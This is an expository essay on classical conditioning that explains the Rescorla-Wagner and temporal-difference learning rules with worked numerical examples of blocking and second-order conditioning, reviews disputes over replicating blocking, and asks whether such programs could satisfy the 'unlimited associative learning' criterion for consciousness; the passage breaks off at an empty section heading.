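# Rescorla-Wagner and temporal-difference learning as machine models of conditioning, and the test of unlimited associative learning

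## Conditioning experiments and the idea of unlimited associative learning

In Pavlovian conditioning, also called classical conditioning, an animal learns to respond to one event because that event predicts another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied it in dogs that began to salivate at a signal for food. Two short mathematical rules have shaped many of the later attempts to explain it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published one in 1972, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the other, the temporal-difference (TD) model, during the 1980s. Both rules adjust the learner's predictions according to prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner predicted, and both can run on any computer.

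That last fact matters to a debate about consciousness. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that an open-ended form of associative learning, unlimited associative learning (UAL), is a sign that an animal is conscious. If a small program can learn this way, the sign may be too easy for machines to satisfy. Judging this requires some knowledge of conditioning experiments, because most of the features that define UAL are named after their results.

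### A light, a tone and food

A hungry rat is in a small chamber with a lamp, a loudspeaker and a food cup. Every four minutes or so the lamp comes on for ten seconds, and as it goes off two pellets drop into the cup. At first the rat doesn't associate the lamp with food. After enough trials it goes to the cup while the lamp is still lit, before the food arrives. The experiment in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* began almost exactly this way, with 16 trials a day for eight days and photobeams in the cup to detect the rat's visits.

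The food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the rat without training. The light is the conditioned stimulus (CS), an initially neutral event that comes to predict the US, and the visit to the cup during the light is the conditioned response. Acquisition is the growth of that response over trials in which food follows the light. Extinction is its decline when the light keeps coming on without food. Models of conditioning give each stimulus an associative strength or value (V), a number for how strongly it predicts the US. Experimenters can observe the rat's response but not V, and the model's V has to rise and fall with that response.

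Experiments on fear show how quickly conditioning can happen. Rats that are pressing a bar for food stop pressing when they expect a shock, and Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, used this pause to measure conditioning. He divided the number of bar presses during a three-minute signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means that the rat almost stopped pressing. After 16 trials in which a noise ended in shock, the median ratio was 0.02. Kamin then presented the noise without shock, and by the eighth such trial the ratio had risen to 0.33.

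Rescorla (1988), in *Pavlovian Conditioning*, rejected almost every part of the account that many textbooks still give, in which the CS takes over the response that the US originally evoked. A rat jumps about when shocked but goes still when it hears a tone that signals shock. A pigeon pecks at a lit disc that signals food, but it doesn't peck at a tone that signals the same food and only becomes more active. So the lack of one particular response is poor evidence that an animal has learned nothing, and a model that gets V right still needs an account of how V turns into behaviour.

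Pairing is also less important than textbooks suggested. In one of Rescorla's experiments, rats heard two-minute tones and received brief shocks. One group received shocks only during the tone. A second group received the same shocks plus others between tones, so that shock was equally likely whether the tone was on or off. Tone and shock coincided equally often in both groups, but only the first group, for which the tone predicted shock, learned to fear the tone. This is why a conditioning experiment needs a control group that receives the same events in a different arrangement. Without one, a rat that visits the cup more often during the light might just be more active in a place where it gets food.

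### Blocking

Blocking is the finding that an animal learns little about a new stimulus when the experimenter adds it to one that already predicts the US. In the running example, a rat first learns that the light predicts food. Then the light and a tone come on together, and food follows. Finally, the tone comes on alone. A control rat skips the first phase. Both rats have heard the tone paired with food equally often, but the control rat goes to the cup when it hears the tone and the pretrained rat largely does not.

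Kamin's original version used noise, light and shock, with between 8 and 20 rats in a group. The light was the added stimulus, and these were the results when it came on alone:

| Earlier training (every trial ended in shock) | Later training (every trial ended in shock) | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| None | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
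| Noise, 16 trials | Noise, 8 more trials | 0.44 |
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |

Eight trials with the compound were enough to make untrained rats fear the light. Rats that already feared the noise were no more afraid of the light after the same eight trials than rats that had never been exposed to it. Extensive experience with noise and shock does not by itself explain this result, because the rats in the last row had the same trials in the opposite order and were clearly more afraid of the light than those trained on the noise first, even though their last exposure to the light was four days earlier.

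The pretrained rats did notice the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last trial with noise alone to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before the light could have signalled anything. Kamin also found that blocking was only partial if he stopped the noise training early. If he extinguished the fear of noise before adding the light, the blocking disappeared, but if he extinguished it after the compound trials, the blocking remained. Any model of blocking must explain these findings as well as the basic effect.

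The procedure also works with food. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, rats first learned that two lights led to two kinds of pellet. The experimenters then added new sounds to the lights and gave the same pellets. Rats ordinarily do not learn about sounds added this way.

### Second-order, delay and trace conditioning

In second-order conditioning, a stimulus gains strength from being paired with a trained CS, without ever being paired with the US. For example, a rat learns that a light predicts food. Then, with no food in the chamber, a tone comes on just before the light. If the rat starts going to the food cup during the tone, the light has reinforced responding to the tone, as food earlier reinforced responding to the light. Pavlov saw this in his dogs, though *Higher-Order Conditioning* quotes him calling such responses "in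 most cases very weak". They can be stronger, as in Rescorla's pigeons, which were pecking readily at second-order signals after eight trials.

An animal might respond to the tone without second-order conditioning, either because the tone resembles the light or because any new sound arouses the animal. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a version of the temporal-difference model, describes an experiment by Peter Holland and Rescorla that controlled for both possibilities. One group of animals received light paired with food, then a click paired with the light. A second group also received light paired with food, but then received the click and light separately. A third group received light and food separately, so the light had no learned value when it was later paired with the click. Responding to the click counts as second-order conditioning only if it exceeds the level in both comparison groups.

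In delay conditioning the light stays on until the food arrives, while in trace conditioning the light goes off and the food comes after an empty gap. Many animals learn across the gap, and the rat comes to visit the cup after the light has gone off, but learning is usually slower than with delay conditioning. The usual control is an unpaired group, which gets the same lights and pellets at unrelated times. A delay group with the same interval from the start of the light to the food is also useful, because it separates the effect of the gap from the effect of a longer wait. The experimenter also has to make sure that the gap is empty, which is hard with smells because they linger.

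### Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal

Ginsburg and Jablonka worked out their view over two decades and set it out at length in a 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. The most usable statement is a later primer that they wrote with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. According to Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, associative learning is unlimited when it has five features:

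1. The CS can be a compound, a pattern of distinguishable features such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
2. The CS can be novel, meaning that it triggers no reflex and has no earlier link with a US or with past reinforcement.
3. There is second-order conditioning, so that long chains of associations can build up.
4. There is trace conditioning.
5. Values are easy to rewrite. If the food becomes worthless after training (the procedure known as outcome devaluation), the animal quickly adjusts.

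Associative learning is called "unlimited" when the possible associations far outnumber those that any animal could form in a lifetime, even though some constraints remain. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) gives two examples of limited associative learning. The sea slug *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger reflexes, so it fails the novelty criterion. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only been shown to learn about the separate elements of a compound stimulus, so it fails the criterion for compound stimuli. On this view, limited learning is not evidence of consciousness.

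Ginsburg and Jablonka connect learning to consciousness through what they call a transition marker, an idea they took from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for it: a boundary, metabolism, stability, information storage, internal regulation, growth, reproduction and death. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one property that could not have arisen without all of these, so that finding it would show that the transition to life was complete. He chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as DNA allows.

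Birch and colleagues follow the same steps for consciousness. They list eight hallmarks that they think researchers of different schools would accept as jointly sufficient for experience in a living organism. They then argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight when it evolves in an organism.

| Hallmark | Why UAL is supposed to need it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | To bring together information from several senses |
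| Binding and differentiation | To build compound stimuli out of features |
| Selective attention and exclusion | To pick those stimuli out from the background |
| Intentionality (representing the world and the body) | To represent stimuli when storing links between them |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of associations |
| An evaluative system | To learn from reinforcement at all |
| Agency and embodiment | To select actions and learn what they lead to |
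| Registration of self and other | To tell the effects of one's own actions from outside events |

Each of these arguments is about a sentence long in the primer, and most require only "some basic form" of the hallmark. How much they show depends on how basic that form may be. According to the primer, any classical conditioning based on reinforcement requires an evaluative system, so *Aplysia* must have one too, and storing a link between two stimuli is a modest sort of representation. The claim that the eight hallmarks suffice for consciousness is also disputable. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents that state, and Birch and colleagues accept that a defender of such a theory will reject their list.

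An animal with UAL counts as conscious, but an animal without it may still be conscious. UAL serves as a marker only for organisms that evolved.

The definition has also changed over time. Bronfman and colleagues gave three conditions in 2016: compounds, novelty and second-order conditioning. The 2019 book kept the same three, according to Birch's review, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019). The 2020 primer added trace conditioning and rewritable values, so a program that meets the 2016 conditions could still fail the 2020 test. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) regroup the material into four capacities and add that these imply representations of goals that guide the animal's behaviour. The five features from 2020 are the clearest version for testing a machine.

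### Where blocking and prediction error fit

Blocking is not among the five features, so a machine that reproduces Kamin's blocking result in rats does not meet any of them by doing so. A blocking experiment does present light and tone together, but the experimenter then tests the tone alone to see how much the animal learned about it. The compound learning that Bronfman and colleagues require is a response to the combination and not to its parts, as when food follows light and tone together but never follows either one alone.

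Prediction error plays a larger part in the theory than blocking does. Bronfman and colleagues hold that only unanticipated events lead to learning, and they cite blocking as the demonstration. They include prediction error in their diagram of the system behind UAL and tie it to selective attention, since an animal that learns only from surprises ignores most of what it perceives. But they describe it as a property of associative learning in general, including the limited kind, so UAL needs it but much simpler learners have it too. Their evidence from animals fits this reading, since they count arthropods among the groups with UAL and use honeybees as a leading example, while noting that it is unsettled whether honeybees show blocking at all. They once mention blocking, along with second-order conditioning, as a reason to think that some land snails might have UAL, which makes it at most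 a hint.

### Three claims inside the word "reproduces"

People often say that a model reproduces second-order conditioning, or that a program does. The phrase can carry three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the model fits the data. *SSCC TD* feeds a simulated version of Holland and Rescorla's trials to a temporal-difference model and compares the output with what the animals did. The model succeeds if its output rises and falls in the right groups. This kind of fit provides little evidence about what goes on inside the animal, because quite different calculations can produce the same learning curve.

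A stronger claim is that the machine and the animal learn in the same way. Machines certainly learn by such rules. Rescorla pointed out that the delta rule, a standard way of adjusting connections in the neural networks of the 1980s, is virtually identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Whether a rat's brain follows the rule is a separate question, and behaviour alone may not settle it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts how these rules came out of animal experiments, passed through computer science and returned to biology in the 1990s as an account of dopamine neurons. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because people designed some of the resemblance to animals into the programs. Recordings from neurons are better evidence of a shared mechanism than another good fit to the behaviour the rule was based on.

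The strongest claim is that the machine has the same capacity that the data show in the animal. When a rat learns that a tone predicts a light that predicted food, it has picked out the tone and the light from everything else in the chamber, and it could have done so with countless other sights and sounds. In a typical simulation, the programmer supplies "tone" and "light" as two separate inputs. Because UAL is a claim about capacity, a good fit can't establish it: a model may match the learning curve perfectly and still have a much narrower capacity than the rat.

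Yet the evidence for UAL in animals is less direct than the theory might suggest. Honeybees can learn about novel compound patterns and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but when Birch reviewed the book, nobody had tested them for second-order conditioning with novel compounds. The primer reports a similar gap for rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish. Separate studies had found the elements of UAL, but no one had tested second-order trace conditioning on compound stimuli. Jablonka and Ginsburg now write that UAL has been found in all tested vertebrates. If goldfish can be credited with UAL without having passed a single combined test, it is hard to see why a program should have to show everything in one experiment.

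## The Rescorla-Wagner rule and how it produces blocking

Until the late 1960s, many theories of learning held that an animal links two events, such as a light and a shock, if they happen close together often enough. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) gives a 1951 model by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller as an example. Blocking was evidence against this view because Kamin's two main groups had the same eight pairings of light with shock, but only the rats with no earlier training came to fear the light.

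Kamin proposed that a shock produces learning only when it surprises the animal, perhaps because surprise makes the animal look back over what it has just perceived. If so, making the shock surprising again should undo the blocking. He trained rats on a noise that signalled a 1-milliamp shock, then added the light and raised the shock to 4 milliamps. The median ratio to the light was 0.14, which means strong fear, against 0.45 for rats that received the weak shock throughout. Rats that received the strong shock from the beginning had a ratio of 0.36, so the stronger fear was due mostly to the change in the shock rather than its strength.

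"Surprise" is a loose word, though. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned it into something that anyone can calculate.

### The equation

After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by this amount:

**ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)**

- ΔV is the change in one stimulus's associative strength on one trial. Stimuli that were absent keep the strength they had.
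- α is the salience of that stimulus, a number between 0 and 1. A loud tone has a higher α than a faint one.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the US, also between 0 and 1. It can have one value for trials with the US and another for trials without it.
- λ is the total strength that the US can support. It is higher for a strong shock than for a weak one, and zero when no US occurs.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present, which is the learner's overall prediction.

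The term in brackets is the prediction error. It is positive when the US is more than the learner predicted, negative when it is less, and zero when the prediction is right, at which point learning stops.

The rule's distinctive predictions come from the summation sign. All the stimuli on a trial share one error, λ − ΣV, so when a trained tone already predicts the US, little error is left to strengthen a new light presented with it. If the error for each stimulus depended only on its own strength, λ − V, eight pairings with the US would bring the light to the same strength with or without the tone.

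### Blocking with numbers

This example follows Kamin's order, with the sound trained first and the light added later, but uses a tone instead of his noise and food instead of shock. Let αβ be 0.2 for both stimuli and λ be 1.

On the first tone trial the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so V(tone) rises to 0.2. On the second, the error is 0.8 and V(tone) rises by 0.16, to 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after *n* trials V(tone) is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. After twenty trials it is about 0.988.

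Now the light comes on with the tone, and the same food follows. The error is only 0.012, and the two stimuli gain equally from it, so the light can never gain more than about 0.006. In a control animal for which neither stimulus was trained beforehand, the error starts at 1 and each stimulus ends up at 0.5.

| Compound trials so far | Tone, pretrained animal | Light, pretrained animal | Tone, control animal | Light, control animal |
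|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.004 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 8 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| No limit | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If each stimulus had its own error, the light would reach 0.83 after eight trials in both animals. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe blocking as a subtler case of the levelling-off that occurs late in all conditioning, when further pairings add nothing. The Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for both with the same error term.

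The rule also accounts for most of Kamin's variations. If the tone has had only four trials, V(tone) is 0.59 and the light can still gain 0.2, which is partial blocking. Extinguishing the tone before the compound trials brings V(tone) back towards zero, so the light learns almost as much as in a control animal. Extinguishing the tone afterwards doesn't change the light's strength, because the light is absent on those trials. If λ doubles when the light is added, as it might with a stronger shock, the light can gain about 0.5 and is no longer blocked.

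The rule explains Rescorla's finding about shocks between tones in a similar way, if the chamber counts as a stimulus. Shocks without the tone give the chamber associative strength. When the tone comes on, the chamber already predicts the shock, so it blocks learning about the tone.

Some of Kamin's data fit the rule less well. His rats became slightly less afraid on the first compound trial, although under the rule, adding a light with no strength should not reduce their fear of the noise. He also found that a second, unexpected shock five seconds after the usual one reduced blocking. Rats that had the double shock from the start learned no faster than rats that had a single shock, so it is hard to explain the reduced blocking by saying that the second shock raises λ.

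### Overshadowing, conditioned inhibition and overexpectation

The same equation covers several other findings in which stimuli compete.

In overshadowing, a weak stimulus gains little when trained together with a strong one, even if neither has been trained before. Suppose αβ is 0.2 for a light and 0.05 for a faint noise. The light gains four times as much on every trial, so the light finishes at 0.8 and the noise at 0.2, though the noise would have reached 1 by itself. Kamin saw a large effect of this kind. After eight trials with a light and a 50-decibel noise, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. However, the rule predicts that the split is permanent, and Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite work in which animals learned to lick less during a signal and overshadowing diminished with extended training.

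Conditioned inhibition is learning that a stimulus signals the absence of the US. The experimenter presents a tone with food on some trials, and the same tone with a light and no food on others. When V(tone) is 1 and no food comes, the error is −1, so both stimuli lose 0.2. The food trials restore V(tone) but don't change V(light), so V(light) keeps falling until it reaches −1 and cancels V(tone). A stimulus with negative strength should also reduce responding when it accompanies another trained CS, which is the usual test for inhibition.

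One of Kamin's experiments shows the start of this process. Rats that feared a noise went through eight trials without shock, either with the noise alone or with the light added. With the settings used above, the summed prediction should fall faster when two stimuli share the loss. Fear did fall faster with the light, and by the eighth trial the ratio was 0.41, against 0.33 without it. But the noise should also have kept more of its strength in the rats that had the light, about 0.49 against 0.16, because the light took half the loss. When Kamin then presented the noise alone, the rats that had seen the light were more afraid of it, with a ratio of 0.17 against 0.33 in the others.

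In overexpectation, the oddest of these effects, two stimuli lose strength even though food follows them on every trial. If a tone and a light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual amount of food, their combined prediction is 2. The food is worth only 1, so the error is −1 and both strengths fall toward 0.5. Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, includes overexpectation among the effects that models of this type predicted before anyone had observed them. Overexpectation is therefore better evidence for a shared error than blocking, which Rescorla and Wagner already knew about when they wrote the equation.

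### The same rule in engineering

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a method for adjusting circuits that learn from examples. The circuit multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get a prediction. It then compares this with the correct answer *d* and changes each weight:

**Δwᵢ = η(d − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ**

Here η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule if *x* is 1 for a present stimulus and 0 for an absent one, and if *w* stands for V, *d* for λ and η for αβ. Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the two rules are nearly identical. They differ in that Widrow and Hoff allowed inputs of any size, while Rescorla and Wagner allowed learning rates to vary between stimuli and between trials with and without the US.

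The method is also known as least mean squares because, over many trials, the weights settle close to the values that minimize the average squared error. The squared error on one trial is (d − Σwⱼxⱼ)², and its slope with respect to one weight is −2 times the error times that weight's input. The equation changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input, so each update is a small step against the slope. Engineers have used this method for jobs such as cancelling echoes on telephone lines, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule is literally machine learning.

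During the compound trials the tone and light always occur together, so strengths of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 all fit the data equally well and predict the food perfectly. The program stops changing the strengths once it reaches any pair that works. If the tone has already been trained, its strength starts near 1 and the light's starts at 0, so the program stops with the light's strength still close to 0. The calculation produces blocking without involving attention to the light or any judgement that it is redundant.

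The equation has been used outside conditioning research. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications to verbal learning, social psychology, judgements of correlation and colour aftereffects.

### The wrong sign for second-order conditioning

Suppose V(tone) is 1, and the experimenter presents a new click with the tone and gives no food. In an animal, the click can come to produce the same response as the tone. Under the rule, λ is 0 because there is no US, and the prediction is 1, so the change is 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2. The click's strength starts at zero and falls to −0.2 after one trial. After eight trials it is −0.49, which makes the click a signal that food will not come. Rescorla's pigeons were pecking readily at second-order signals after the same number of trials.

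Changing α and β cannot fix this, because both are positive and the error is negative. The rule treats second-order conditioning the same way as conditioned inhibition, because both procedures present a trained stimulus and a new one without the US. In a second-order experiment the click usually comes just before the tone, but the rule uses only the fact that both occurred on the trial.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule could treat a trained CS as a US, a possibility that *SSCC TD* mentions, but it would then need separate errors for the click and the tone. With the tone as a US, λ is above zero on the click trials and the click gains strength. The tone loses strength on those same trials because it no longer leads to food, and that requires λ to be zero. Using separate errors would mean giving up the shared error that produced blocking. Temporal-difference learning avoids the problem by counting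 the next prediction towards the error.

### A rule without time

The equation uses only which stimuli occurred on a trial and whether the US occurred. A delay trial and a trace trial both contain a light and food, so the rule predicts identical learning curves for them, even though animals usually learn more slowly when there is a gap between the light and the food.

A modeller can choose a lower α for the trace group, but that assumes the result instead of deriving it from the rule. Cutting the trial into one-second slices and treating each as a trial makes the prediction worse, because the light and the food then never occur in the same slice and the light gains no associative strength. The rule's inability to handle timing is a serious gap because timing has large effects on conditioning. Balkenius and Morén, in *Computational Models of Classical Conditioning*, cite rabbit blinking experiments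 in which the best interval between signal and US was about a quarter of a second, and conditioning weakened at longer intervals.

There are other well-known failures:

- **Latent inhibition.** Animals learn more slowly about a light that they have already seen many times without consequence, but on the rule those early trials have no error and change nothing.
- **Spontaneous recovery.** An extinguished response often returns after a rest, whereas V stays where extinction left it.
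- **Faster relearning.** Animals relearn an extinguished association more quickly than they first learned it, but a V that has returned to zero has no trace of its earlier value.
- **Backward blocking.** People who see two possible causes together, and later learn that one of them is sufficient, often lower their estimate of the other, though the rule can't change the strength of an absent stimulus.

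Kamin's reversed-order group received noise and light together before noise alone, as in a backward-blocking experiment. Those rats feared the light less than rats without the later noise training, but Kamin attributed this to the four days that had passed. A rule can use a shared error without having all these faults, and a more elaborate model can still have them. Balkenius and Morén examined five later models that calculate from moment to moment, and none produced spontaneous recovery.

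### How reliable is blocking?

Kamin called blocking robust and easy to reproduce, and textbooks described it the same way. Maes and colleagues assumed this was true when they set out to find a dependable procedure for studying its mechanisms. They ran fifteen experiments in Leuven and Los Angeles, four with mice and eleven with rats, some using fear and others food, and none produced a significant blocking effect.

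The last experiment, which used 60 rats and a plan registered in advance, was an exact copy of one published in 2008. The rats first learned about one sound, then received a sound and a light together. At the test they hardly responded to the light, whether or not the sound paired with it was the one they had been trained on. A later day of training with light and food showed that they could learn about the light. Across all fifteen experiments, Maes and colleagues calculated that the results were nearly eight times more likely if there was no blocking effect than if there was one.

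Maes and colleagues still think that blocking exists. They suspect that it depends on details nobody has identified, that failed attempts have tended to stay unpublished, and that some of the successes come from poor control groups. Kamin's control rats had no noise training, so they had never been shocked when they first saw the light. The pretrained rats had already had sixteen shocks and might simply have been getting used to them. Kamin's reversed-order group doesn't fully rule this out, because those rats had their extra shocks after the compound trials. Maes and colleagues instead gave their control animals as many USs in the first phase as the pretrained animals, but paired them with a different stimulus.

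Soto replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the fifteen experiments, the original and added stimuli were of the same kind, usually two sounds. According to several newer models, animals tend to treat similar stimuli as a single whole when they occur together. What they learned about the first stimulus then carries over only partly to the pair, so the US is still somewhat surprising and blocking is weaker. In three of the other five experiments, the control animals barely responded to the added stimulus, so the pretrained animals could hardly respond less. The remaining two experiments, both with mice, may have failed by chance or because of how the mice were trained. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, found that a visual stimulus blocked learning in mice after 200 trials but not after 80, while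 a sound blocked it after either number.

In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues were not persuaded by Soto's explanation. Other laboratories had reported blocking with two sounds, and the newer models predict no blocking at all only under an extreme assumption about how animals combine stimuli. They also found little sign of the poor carry-over that Soto's explanation needs. Training records existed for five of the ten experiments with similar stimuli. Responding dropped in only two of those five when the new stimulus was added to the old one, and neither drop was significant. The statistics also counted against Soto. Judging by published effect sizes, each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the chance of all ten failing was below 0.01%.

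That last figure warrants some caution because it assumes that the published effects are accurate. If journals have favoured successful experiments, the true effects are smaller and a run of failures is less surprising. But that would also mean the literature overstates blocking, which is roughly what Maes and colleagues argued. Soto's explanation remains possible, though he said nobody had directly tested whether similar stimuli reduce blocking. On present evidence, blocking looks real but much harder to produce than its reputation suggests.

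Soto is more convincing when he says that the case for shared-error learning never depended on blocking alone. Overshadowing, conditioned inhibition, overexpectation and Rescorla's work on shocks between tones also support it. He accepts that the 1972 rule can't explain the failures to find blocking.

### What blocking can test

Blocking is easy for a model to reproduce. All five models that Balkenius and Morén simulated did so, though they work quite differently. Other theories explain blocking without a shared error. In some, the animal stops attending to a stimulus that adds no information. In the comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel proposed in 1988, the rat does learn about the light, but it responds less at the test because it compares the light with the better predictor that used to accompany it. If an animal shows blocking, any of these accounts might be right.

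The replication dispute raises a different worry, that a model may predict blocking too readily. If the tone is well trained and doesn't resemble the light, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts almost complete blocking whatever the learning rates. In real animals, blocking is sometimes complete, sometimes partial and sometimes absent. The rule could still fit some of these results because V can't be observed directly. In Sanderson's mice, for example, V might have kept rising between trials 80 and 200 even if the response had levelled off. But if modellers can always adjust the link between V and behaviour after seeing the results, those results are a weak test of the rule.

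So failing to block should not by itself rule out a program as a model of animal learning. Blocking is also weak evidence in a program's favor, because a simple engineering algorithm from the 1960s can produce it. A more informative test would be whether a model, with its settings fixed beforehand, predicts when blocking will be weak, when a change in the US will remove it, and how much associative strength two trained stimuli will lose when they occur together.

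## Temporal-difference learning and second-order conditioning

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gets second-order conditioning wrong because it compares the learner's prediction only with the US. TD learning corrects this by also including a rise in the prediction itself in the error. When a rat hears a tone that signals food, its prospects improve, and whatever came before the tone was a sign of that improvement.

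### Deriving the error

Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, began by asking what exactly the learner is predicting. "The US on this trial" won't do, because only the experimenter knows where a trial begins and ends. "All future USs" won't do either, since animals learn more about a CS when the US follows it closely. Sutton and Barto therefore proposed that the learner predicts a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes:

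**V(t) = r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …**

The temporal-difference model divides time into short steps. V(t), the prediction at step t, is the sum of the values of all the stimuli present, and r(t+1) is the reward at the next step, or zero if there is none. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a food pellet worth 1 contributes 1 to the prediction when it is one step away, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three.

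Everything after the first term is γ times the same sum, started one step later, and V(t+1) is the learner's prediction of that later sum. So if the predictions are correct:

**V(t) = r(t+1) + γV(t+1)**

While the learner is still learning, the two sides differ. The difference is the TD error:

**δ = r(t+1) + γV(t+1) − V(t)**

The learner then changes the value of every stimulus that was present at step t by αδ, where α is a single learning rate that replaces both α and β in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The error is positive if the latest step brought more food, or a better prospect of food, than V(t) predicted.

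This simplest version is TD(0). The zero means each error changes only the prediction from one step earlier. Other versions keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent stimuli, so that an error can also change earlier predictions.

### Bootstrapping

This error depends on V(t+1), which is only an estimate and may be a bad one early in training. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained why learning from it can still make sense. For example, a forecaster might predict each day the chance of rain on Saturday, giving 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method corrects all of the week's forecasts on Saturday, using the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, whatever happens on Saturday.

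Computer scientists use the term bootstrapping for learning one prediction from a later one. It works because Tuesday's forecast uses information that Monday's lacked. If Tuesday's forecast is wrong, Monday's may move the wrong way for a while. But the forecaster corrects Friday's forecast using only the actual weather, and over many weeks these corrections spread back to the earlier days' forecasts. The forecaster also has less to remember, since each correction needs only two successive forecasts. Arthur Samuel used the same principle in a 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

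When the outcome arrives one step after the prediction, the temporal-difference error is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner error, because there is no later prediction to learn from. Suppose a light and a tone come on together for one step, and only food follows. No predictive stimulus is present at the next step, so V(t+1) is zero. The reward r(t+1) is what Rescorla and Wagner called λ, and V(t) is the sum of the two stimuli's strengths, so the error is λ − ΣV. Sutton made the same point in engineering terms, noting that TD methods have no advantage over the Widrow-Hoff rule in single-step problems.

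The TD model therefore inherits the older rule's account of blocking, provided that the two stimuli start and stop together.

### Second-order conditioning with numbers

Suppose that training with food has given a light a value of 1. A tone then comes on for one step, the light replaces it for the next step, and no food follows. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1.

On the first trial, the step from tone to light brings no food, but the prediction goes from 0 to 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the tone gains 0.09. Then the light goes off and nothing follows. The error is now 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the light loses 0.1.

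The light loses a tenth of its remaining value on every trial, which leaves it at 0.9ⁿ after *n* trials. The tone's value moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9 times the light's current value. Working this through gives a simple formula:

**V(tone) = 0.1 × n × 0.9ⁿ**

| Trials | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
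| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The tone's value peaks at about 0.35 on trials nine and ten, then fades because the light has too little value left to support it. Its decline lags behind the light's, so the tone has the higher value from the eleventh trial. With the same learning rate, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would steadily lower the tone's value towards −0.5.

With a lower learning rate, the tone's value peaks later but not much lower. At a rate of 0.01, it peaks at 0.33 around trial 100. So if both stimuli's values change slowly and with the same learning rate, the tone's value reaches only about a third of the light's original value, which may be one reason Pavlov found second-order responses so weak. If the experimenter could keep the light's value at 1, the tone's value would climb to 0.9.

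### The rise and fall in animals

Animals show a similar pattern. In Rescorla's early experiments with rats, second-order responding appeared at the start of training and declined over later sessions. By the end, the second-order stimulus had become a conditioned inhibitor and reduced responding to another trained stimulus. In the example above, by contrast, the tone's value approaches zero and never goes below it.

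Extinction of the first-order stimulus also can't be the whole reason for the decline. In *Trial number and compound stimuli temporal relationship as joint determinants*, Stout, Escobar and Miller gave rats trials on which a stimulus signalled foot shock, mixed with trials on which the same stimulus accompanied a new one without shock. Although the first stimulus was paired with shock throughout, fear of the new stimulus still declined and inhibition grew as the number of compound trials increased. The decline was faster when the two stimuli were simultaneous than when one came before the other. TD(0) predicts inhibition from simultaneous pairings. But if the new stimulus comes first and ends as the trained one begins, TD(0) predicts that the new stimulus will keep a positive value for as long as the trained one does.

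The model does better at predicting what happens if the experimenter later extinguishes the light by itself. In TD learning the tone has its own stored value, so presenting the light alone does not affect it. *Higher-Order Conditioning*, a review by Robert Honey and Dominic Dwyer, lists several experiments in which second-order responding survived extinction of the first-order stimulus, though it has not always done so. These results are hard to explain if the tone makes the animal think of the light and the light makes it think of food, because extinguishing the light should then break that chain.

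### The 1987 and 1990 simulations

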